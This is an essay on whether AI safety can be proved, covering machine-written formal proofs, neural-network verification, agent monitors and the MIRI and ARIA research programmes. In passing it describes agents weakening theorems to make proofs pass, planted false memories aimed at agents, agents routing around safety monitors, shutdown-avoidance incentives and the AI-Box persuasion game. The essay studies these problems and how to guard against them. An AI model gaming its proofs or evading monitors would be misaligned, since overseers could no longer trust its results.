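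The seL4 team had to write down what a kernel should do. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, avoided most of that work by starting from fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds random inputs to a library and checks for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Each test already contains the requirement that the program finish without crashing. Claude proved that this requirement holds for every input up to a certain size, whereas a fuzz test checks only a sample of them.

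EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 compiled test programs from 123 libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. (A memory-safety error occurs when a program uses memory it should not access, and attackers often exploit such errors.) The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker of a system called Rocq confirmed the results.

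The proofs are fairly limited. They concern a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. Most laptops and phones use other processors. The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the test program reaches. Claude had to patch some libraries first, so for those the guarantee applies to the patched version. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe.

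OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The report adds that the proofs do not cover multithreading, libraries that a program loads while it runs, or faulty hardware.

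"Does not crash" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each library. But it doesn't cover whether a program does its job. Insulin pump software that delivered an overdose of 1,000 units and then exited normally would meet this specification.

Two smaller results from the same project have richer specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers had to test whether that description matches Python, rather than prove it, because nobody has a complete formal account of what Python is supposed to do. They ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the usual one, and the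 results agreed 99.95% of the time. The differences, perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases.

### A proof about Signal

Tegmark said in 2025 that his group was verifying Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Google DeepMind announced its own proof about Signal's code in November 2026. AI agents wrote the proof in four weeks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts its length at over three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, a figure from the accompanying paper.

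This security specification requires much more than the absence of crashes. An eavesdropper must not be able to read or forge messages. Someone who steals the current keys must not be able to read earlier messages, and after such a theft the conversation must eventually become private again. DeepMind's team proved these properties for the compiled machine code of a small test program that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages.

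The proof leaves out key generation. If the app chose predictable keys, an eavesdropper could read everything and the theorem would still be true. The proof also assumes that the underlying cryptography is strong. Anthropic and OpenAI's December announcement called this kind of assumption into question for some algorithms.

DeepMind's team also took two bugs that Signal had fixed and put them back into test versions of the program. The agents then proved that each version violated one of the security theorems. This is a sensible way to test a specification, because one that was too weak might have let the old bugs through, but it works only for mistakes that somebody has already made.

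Messaging software is unusually well suited to formal proof because cryptographers have spent decades working out what "private" should mean, and their definitions do not depend on who is talking or what they are saying. An AGI's specification would also have to cover the content of messages, such as whether a message helps someone make a virus.

### The parts that nobody proves

In *Prediction* (2025), published in December, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that it does not matter if a language model makes up nonsense when writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. This argument has held up well, but the checker examines only the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzz-tested a verified version of zlib and found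 a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that was running the verified program.

One remedy is to prove properties of the final machine code, as both autumn projects did. Then nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers and many laptops, and believes it is the first published.

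In exchange, people have to trust a mathematical model of the processor. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, calls the trusted part of such projects "still huge" because it includes the machine and the operating system's behaviour. The Signal proof relies on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules, three times the length of all of seL4's C code. A mistake in these lines could make a correct proof irrelevant, and people have to find such mistakes by reading and testing.

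Keles wants people to say which properties of which program have been proved, rather than call software "formally verified". Readers used to be able to assume that a verified program had a worthwhile specification, because a proof took years and other experts examined the specification. AI can now produce such proofs much faster than experts can examine the specifications. The same advice applies to "provably safe AGI", a phrase that doesn't specify which property is to be proved.

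AI agents can also undermine a proof by changing the theorem. If an agent cannot prove that the pump never exceeds 10 units, it might replace "10" with "10,000" and prove that weaker claim instead. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a workflow that guards against this by barring agents from editing specifications, axioms or the program itself while they work on proofs, unless a person explicitly approves.

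*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) follows a similar rule. Agents completed 22 proofs about liblzma's functions, and people approved every change to a specification. The library is part of xz-utils, a compression package in which someone planted a back door that came to light in 2024. Such proofs are useful because memory-safety errors account for about 70% of exploited vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. But even a complete set of them would not have stopped the xz-utils attack, because the attacker tampered with the way the package was built and released and, as the paper acknowledges, the attack did not involve a memory-safety error.

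### How good AI is at writing verified code

In a 2025 talk, Tegmark reported results for what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. The AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the reasoning, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

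The figure for Lean is now well out of date. Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, and GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Yao used a subset of the tasks and a different procedure. The procedure seems to have mattered a great deal. With something close to the original method and no extended reasoning, the leading American models did about as well as their predecessors. The gains came when Yao let a model call Lean repeatedly, search its library of known theorems and try each task up to 50 times.

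Most of those tasks are small. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can verify a whole collection of connected files. In one example, GPT-5.5 proved all 79 specifications of a blockchain contract that keeps a tamper-evident record of deposits. The proofs take up 6,052 lines, most of them for 99 helper theorems that the model devised. One required theorem has a two-line proof because it uses a helper theorem whose own proof is 94 lines long. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said AI still lacked this skill of breaking a proof into parts.

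Translating existing proofs now takes less human effort too. Theorem reported in February 2026 that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, where doing it by hand would have taken an estimated 2.75 person-years. By November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) described a six-week translation of CompCert, a verified C compiler that was one of the field's great achievements. These results overstate how quickly AI could verify a new compiler, because a translator starts with a design that is known to work.

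A high score also means little if the specifications are bad. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, another set of Lean tasks, with the help of three AI systems. They found arguable errors in the reference specifications of 80 of the 161 tasks. The benchmark's creators had accepted all 80. The programs are short, and the specifications were written by experts trying to get them right. Some of the problems came from descriptions that could reasonably be read in two ways, so an AI could write a defensible specification that didn't match the reference.

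Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, describe the same shift in *The proof is in the spec*. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They have a commercial interest in this claim because their company sells that part, but the CLEVER audit supports it.

### What long mathematical proofs add

Mathematics gives the best evidence of how far machine proving has come. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated around 1637 and Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, and people needed months to verify it. Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at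 Imperial College London who had started a multi-year project with the same aim in 2024, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

The Fermat proof is more than 200 times as long as the first computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark from 2005. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the earlier proof as about 60,000 lines.

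Proof length is therefore a smaller obstacle to verifying complicated systems than it seemed a few years ago. Length hardly affects whether a proof checker can verify a proof, but it makes the argument harder for people to understand. In Dalrymple and colleagues' table, the top level for verifiers differs from the one below it in whether people can understand the argument.

None of this makes it easier to choose a specification. Fermat's Last Theorem is the short statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement for centuries before Wiles proved it, so they can easily confirm that the Lean version matches it. There is no comparable agreement about what it would mean for an AGI to be safe.

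Provers also improve through automatic feedback. In training, a model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and the checker tests each attempt. Specification writers can't improve this way because no program can check whether a specification captures what people meant. AI can suggest cases that a draft has missed and show that two requirements conflict, but a person has to review the result and decide whether it is right.

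A researcher with an exact safety theorem for an AGI could now expect far more help in proving it than in 2023, but the theorem might not have a proof of manageable length. Mathematicians had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude began work on it, whereas nobody has even a rough safety proof for an AGI, or knows how much structure there is in the billions or trillions of weights of a large neural network.

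### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation. Many networks alternate between weighted sums and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two such steps are enough to reproduce the insulin pump from the first section:

```
a = max(0, request)
b = max(0, request − 10)
dose = a − b
```

Suppose that requests range from 0 to 20 units and the dose must never exceed 10. The simplest verifier computes a range for each quantity. Here *a* lies between 0 and 20 and *b* between 0 and 10, so the dose lies between −10 and 20. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit. The separate ranges don't record that *a* and *b* depend on the same request, so that *a* can be 20 only when *b* is 10.

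A more careful verifier splits the problem at each `max`, which gives the same two cases as the original proof. If the request is at most 10, *b* is 0 and the dose equals the request. If it is greater than 10, the dose is request − (request − 10), which is 10.

A network with *n* such steps can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 steps is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice good verifiers can discard most of the cases, because over a small range of inputs many of the steps never switch between zero and non-zero. Katz's team applied its method to 45 networks, each with 300 steps, for ACAS Xu, a drone version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system. For many of them, the team proved that the network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead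 and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed.

Researchers have since proved properties of much larger networks, though mostly narrower ones. The usual property is local robustness, meaning that no slight change to one particular image will alter the label the network gives it. An annual competition for tools that prove such properties began in 2020, and by 2022 its problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network can be easier to verify over a tiny range of inputs than a small network over a wide one.

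Statistical methods scale better still. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to get a guarantee from a network without analysing its internals. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter the result, except for a small chance that the random sample was misleading. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of size up to 0.5, which is equivalent to moving one colour value of a single pixel halfway across its range.

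These guarantees are far from proving that a system will not cause a catastrophe. A proof of robustness around one photograph does not cover the next photograph. Language models have no obvious counterpart to a small change in a pixel, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. The properties people would want to prove, such as that a model never helps anyone make a pathogen, cover an enormous variety of requests that nobody knows how to describe mathematically.

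Understanding how a network works might allow shorter proofs that cover more inputs. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. They tried 102 ways of proving a lower limit on its accuracy, and checked them on 151 versions trained from different random starting settings. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. But the networks also contained many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and the allowances that a short proof had to make for them added up. This problem will probably be much worse in a network that can write a legal brief, which could make it hard to carry out Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract a network's knowledge as clean code.

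A network that acts in the world is even harder to verify, because the proof must also cover its surroundings. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, reviews methods that combine learning with verification. These methods need an accurate model of the dangers in advance, need complete knowledge of how the environment behaves, or do not scale to large problems. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

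One cautious method keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a new behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them, similar to the DNA agent that relies on its most pessimistic theory of toxicology. So far the method works mainly offline, on problems small enough that every situation can be listed in a table, and even there it needs a lot of data. Delgrange proposes having agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse while they learn, but presents this as a research agenda rather than a finished system.

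### Proofs about agents

The software around a model is often easier to prove things about than the model itself. For example, if an AI agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker can plant a false note for it to read later. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system that protects against this and proves some of its properties in Lean. One theorem compares runs of the agent under different attacks and shows that if the records of the conversation match, the agent's operations and replies are the same. The theorem holds for any strategy the agent might use, so nobody needs to understand the model. The third insulin pump, which limits the output of an unknown program M, works on the same principle.

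The theorem covers a single user, and the formal model differs from the real system in ten listed ways. Writing the proofs also revealed mistakes in the specification. More importantly for AGI, the theorem is about interference by outsiders, and an agent whose memory is intact can still choose to do something terrible.

To rule that out, a verifier would have to examine what the agent plans to do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents' plans, and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a whole task.

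Problems start when a language model translates people's requirements from ordinary language into a formal one. On one benchmark, the formal versions were usually well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Suppose a hospital wants its pump never to give a second dose until a nurse has checked the patient. A model might produce a formula requiring only that, if there is a second dose, a nurse checks the patient at some point. The formula is grammatical and looks about right, but a verifier using it would approve a plan to give two doses in a row and send the nurse afterwards.

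This kind of error is worse than a formula that makes no sense, because the software rejects a nonsensical formula and people notice the mistake. A correct proof of the wrong requirement gives them false confidence. The percentages come from one benchmark, and newer models may well do better. But specifications for real systems are long. Even if a model translated each requirement correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of a hundred requirements right only about 37% of the time.

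Other systems leave the plan unchanged and block unsafe actions as they come up. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they often found another unsafe route when the monitor blocked one. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

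All of these numbers are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims on a scale medical researchers use for certainty of evidence, and seven received the lowest grade. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow area, and the verifier tax rests on a single study. That is too little evidence to conclude that monitors remove nearly all of an agent's usefulness. Still, the reason for the result seems likely to last, because a more capable agent will generally be better at finding another route.

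The survey ranks ensuring the safety of whole plans, not just single actions, among the most important open problems. Of these problems, it matters most for preventing a catastrophe. For example, a monitor that checks only single actions would not block a customer who orders ten harmless fragments of DNA from ten machines, even if the fragments could be joined into something dangerous.

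## What have the funded research programmes achieved so far?

The large proofs of 2026 were about ordinary software, but two funded programmes, MIRI's mathematical research and ARIA's Safeguarded AI, have worked more directly towards provably safe AGI. MIRI made this research its main activity in 2013, but by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost confidence in the work. ARIA started its £59 million programme in 2024 and began to redesign it before the halfway point.

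### What MIRI wanted from mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to making AI safe around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built up communities of people who cared about the problem.

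In 2013 the institute changed its name to MIRI, gave up its annual public conference and made mathematics its priority. MIRI (2013) distinguished philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state clearly, from maths problems, such as the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying AI. It hoped to turn philosophy problems into maths problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information in 1948. A clearly stated problem also had the advantage that mathematicians could work on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each. The first, with four participants, produced a logic of probabilities that partly gets around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth.

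MIRI followed with a full research agenda in December 2014, and its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained that the mathematics was meant to state exactly what problem a safe AGI would have to solve, so that engineers could later explain why a particular system solved it. They were not trying to prove an AGI safe, since there was no design to prove anything about.

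They compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching a tree of every possible move and reply. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea lets programmers explain why their shortcuts work. MIRI was looking for a similar idealised method for general intelligence.

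One of MIRI's research problems concerned world models. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have missed this solution. Standard theories of learning treat an agent as separate from its environment, connected only by inputs and outputs, but MIRI wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

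Another problem was how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI expects to score 100 points if it carries on working:

- If shutting down is worth 0 points, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button.
- If shutting down is worth 150 points, it has a reason to press the button itself.
- If shutting down is worth exactly 100 points, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

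Stuart Armstrong had proposed a version of the last option that adjusts the value of shutting down to match the value the AI would otherwise expect. Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution.

MIRI made more progress on reasoning about mathematical facts that nobody has had time to work out. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π has a definite value, but someone who cannot calculate it should presumably give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A self-improving AI would need this kind of reasoning to judge a change to its code without a proof. MIRI reported "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" in *New paper* (2016). Its algorithm, called logical induction, treats probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably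 fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it describes precisely what good reasoning of this kind would be, much as Shannon's tree did for chess.

Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, although they considered it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, because many others were already working on it. They looked for problems that ordinary AI research might not solve and that people could not safely hand over to an AI. They accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was a much larger risk.

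### A research push that "largely failed"

From July 2016, MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, on machine learning. In 2017 its leaders moved their main effort to a new, more engineering-heavy project and kept most of it secret. Nate Soares, the executive director, hoped to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align with their interests. They would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks.

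The project lasted about three years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

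The public research MIRI found most interesting that year included infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. This is relevant to guaranteed safe AI because any world model people write down will probably leave something out.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later described the leaders' view in a comment on an essay by Yudkowsky. They thought the research had produced some results, but that "the fruit is being borne too slowly" for it to matter to humanity's survival.

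MIRI turned to policy in 2023, and in its 2024 strategy update it ranked policy and public communication above research. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

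A MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote to the update that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. But the team that worked on the mathematical foundations left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently, according to a MIRI newsletter. MIRI (2024) concluded that its own alignment research and the wider field's had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

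Opinions of the research itself are more favourable. In a discussion of MIRI (2025), the institute's fundraising appeal, an employee said that, in their personal view, the foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought an ambitious research push around 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An employee's opinion is weak evidence, and MIRI's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to form their own. The public results include real theorems, but none of them gives a method for proving that a neural network is safe, which a developer would need today.

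The cost was modest by AI industry standards. From 2019 to 2023, MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, and roughly $29 million to $36 million in total. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that MIRI had received over $14.7 million by July 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

### ARIA's original plan

Safeguarded AI had more money than MIRI. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and the programme was meant to put that paper's framework into practice.

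Frontier AI (the most capable models) would work in safety-critical fields behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", which would serve as the framework's verifier. For example, an AI's plan for which power stations should run tomorrow would take effect only with a proof that the chance of a blackout was below an agreed limit. ARIA also envisaged uses in clinical trials and telecommunications networks.

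These demonstrations were meant to show that AI could be useful and profitable behind a gatekeeper, which might help build agreement that powerful AI should *only* be deployed in that way. The plan therefore needed political agreement as well as technical success.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools included mathematical languages for world models and specifications, software to store and check proofs, and ways for people to inspect the results. ARIA asked the theory teams for a single "dissertation-length definition of these languages". For machine learning, it planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the AI abilities the gatekeeper needed. Up to five teams received money to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

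### Why ARIA changed the plan

ARIA ended the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and never chose a winner, according to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the money was meant to buy now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default". Dalrymple therefore told colleagues that the most likely outcome was to select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

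ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects in fields such as energy and made cybersecurity the first priority. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director in 2026, set out the new plan that May. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the redesign. AI had advanced faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to tools. International consensus on a gatekeeper had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

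The change in applications makes sense if agreement is unlikely, because a gatekeeper protects the world from powerful AI only if nearly everyone who runs such an AI uses one. In its mid-2026 programme description, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says that rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Verified software is useful even then, because a water company that installs it is better protected against attacks from any AI, including unverified ones.

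Cybersecurity also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme in which the American defence research agency DARPA used formally verified components, including seL4, on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. They withstood sustained attempts to break in. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

The new plan still calls for ambitious tools. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for describing software, physical processes, chance events and Knightian uncertainty, and compares it to the theory behind modern databases. The plan's software would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and many AI agents could work on it in parallel.

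It would also support certificates, which are mathematical objects that guarantee a property and are much easier to check than to find. For example, an energy formula can prove that a weight on a spring will never swing past a certain distance. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but people might train another network to serve as the certificate and check it with a small, trusted program.

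The programme doesn't require blind trust in the AI agents that do the work, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Results since May 2026

The cybersecurity work has only just begun. The first funding call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack it. A further call for builders had a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The builders will work in eight-week cycles, and the attackers will test each finished system. This arrangement is good because attackers may find a weakness that the specification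 omits. In early December, the current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said that the agency would announce the winners of the first call "in the coming months".

The most detailed result that ARIA describes comes from the earlier applications. A team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test them. This is useful groundwork for writing specifications, but ARIA has not yet described a finished system, built under the programme, that runs behind a gatekeeper with a quantitative guarantee. The programme has a year left and most of the cybersecurity work is still to come, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds.

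### What starting early was worth

ARIA's cancelled competition is a good example of early work that turned out to be unnecessary. Companies were going to improve AI's ability to write code and proofs anyway, because customers pay for AI that programs well and proof checkers make it easy to get feedback for training. Within a year of the cancellation, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced machine-written proofs millions of lines long. MIRI's decision in 2014 to leave program verification to others looks sensible for similar reasons.

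But those companies relied on Lean and Rocq, which had taken many years to develop. Ammann likewise counts proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, among the "decades of progress" on which Safeguarded AI can build. Early work on trusted tools has proved useful, even though much of it had nothing to do with AGI.

Specifications and world models have not improved in the same way, although Ammann expects trust to rest on them more and more. MIRI had also concentrated on questions that it thought ordinary AI research might leave unanswered. Other researchers largely did not answer them, and MIRI did not answer most of them either. A problem may need early work because it is neglected, but that does not show that early work will solve it.

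Funders are now trying again on a much larger scale. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, aims to use AI to speed up alignment theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant is about three times what MIRI spent from 2019 to 2023. Coefficient's chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

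Several former members of MIRI's foundations team have joined Resolution, which describes a theoretical proof of safety as the ideal but expects that "we probably have to settle well short of this ideal". Some of its researchers hope to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough time and data and certain assumptions about how training works. They do not plan to prove that real neural networks satisfy those assumptions. Resolution notes that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

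When AI progressed faster than they had expected, MIRI and ARIA responded in opposite ways. MIRI lost hope in research and began seeking an international agreement. ARIA no longer expected an agreement in time, so it turned to research that would be useful without one. Their experience doesn't settle whether research or diplomacy is more promising, but it suggests that a plan that needs both to succeed quickly could easily fail.

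Two programmes are also far too few to estimate the odds of success for a long attempt. They differed in methods, budgets and goals, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. Neither has tested what decades of steady work could achieve. MIRI changed its main line of research after about four years and gave up on the next one after about three. Safeguarded AI will last three and a half years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency normally appoints directors for three years to create urgency. Short terms helped ARIA drop a plan that no longer made sense, but they are a poor way to support work on a problem that may take forty years.

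Neither programme stopped because someone had proved the goal impossible. MIRI's leaders stopped largely because they expected AGI soon, so the case for their decision depends on that forecast. If AGI were 52 years away, as one researcher in MIRI's 2023 poll expected, a few years of slow progress would have been a much weaker reason to give up.

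## Does the history of problems once thought impossible support the attempt?

Experts have dismissed some goals shortly before someone reached them, but other goals that people worked on just as hard really were impossible. Supporters of a long attempt can point to the successes, usually heavier-than-air flight and nuclear energy, and argue that if leading scientists were wrong about those, they may also be wrong to doubt provably safe AGI. However, the sceptics of flight and nuclear energy had better reasons than people now tend to remember.

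### What the sceptics said

In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. He gave no calculation, but the astronomer Simon Newcomb gave reasons for his own doubts in articles published between 1901 and 1903. If an aircraft doubles in length, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Newcomb thought that carrying even one person would take "some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without any new force. Newcomb's scaling rule is correct, but it limits how large an aircraft of a given design can be and doesn't rule out a small one.

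In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He meant the method of the day, firing particles at atoms, and he was right about it. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction, in which an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two. Nine years later, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first sustained chain reaction.

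Newcomb and Rutherford both reasoned from the methods they knew. A 1920 *New York Times* editorial went further and appealed to a law of physics, claiming that a rocket could not work in space because it would have no air to push against. The editorial misapplied the law, since a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon. Some arguments that safe AGI is impossible misapply Turing's and Rice's theorems in a similar way.

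Flight and nuclear energy also had precedents in nature, which provably safe AGI lacks. Birds are heavier than air but fly, and radium gives off energy for centuries, so people knew that both were possible. Humans are an example of general intelligence, but nobody has seen a general intelligence with a proof of its safety.

### Yudkowsky's essays on attempting the impossible

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) concludes that he overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in his first decade of work on AI. In 1998 he told Brian Atkins, later a co-founder of MIRI, that his AI project would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought a small organisation could make a start with open-source software. He calls this plan "entirely wrong" too, but it got him working.

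His explanation is that newcomers to a field call a problem impossible when they can't think of a way to begin. After a year or two of study it may look much easier, but people who give up at once never find out. He does not extend this advice to perpetual motion, because people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run forever.

A second essay from the same year, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, lists "You can't prove an AI correct" among the excuses Yudkowsky used to make. Its main example is his AI-Box Experiment, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer guard to release it. He won the first two games, against people who could not imagine any words that would change their minds. He then played three more for larger stakes, against people who seemed merely curious, and won one and lost two.

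The first two games suggest that failing to imagine a solution is weak evidence that none exists. But persuading a volunteer is very different from proving a theorem about an AGI, and Yudkowsky admits that the game never seemed impossible to him.

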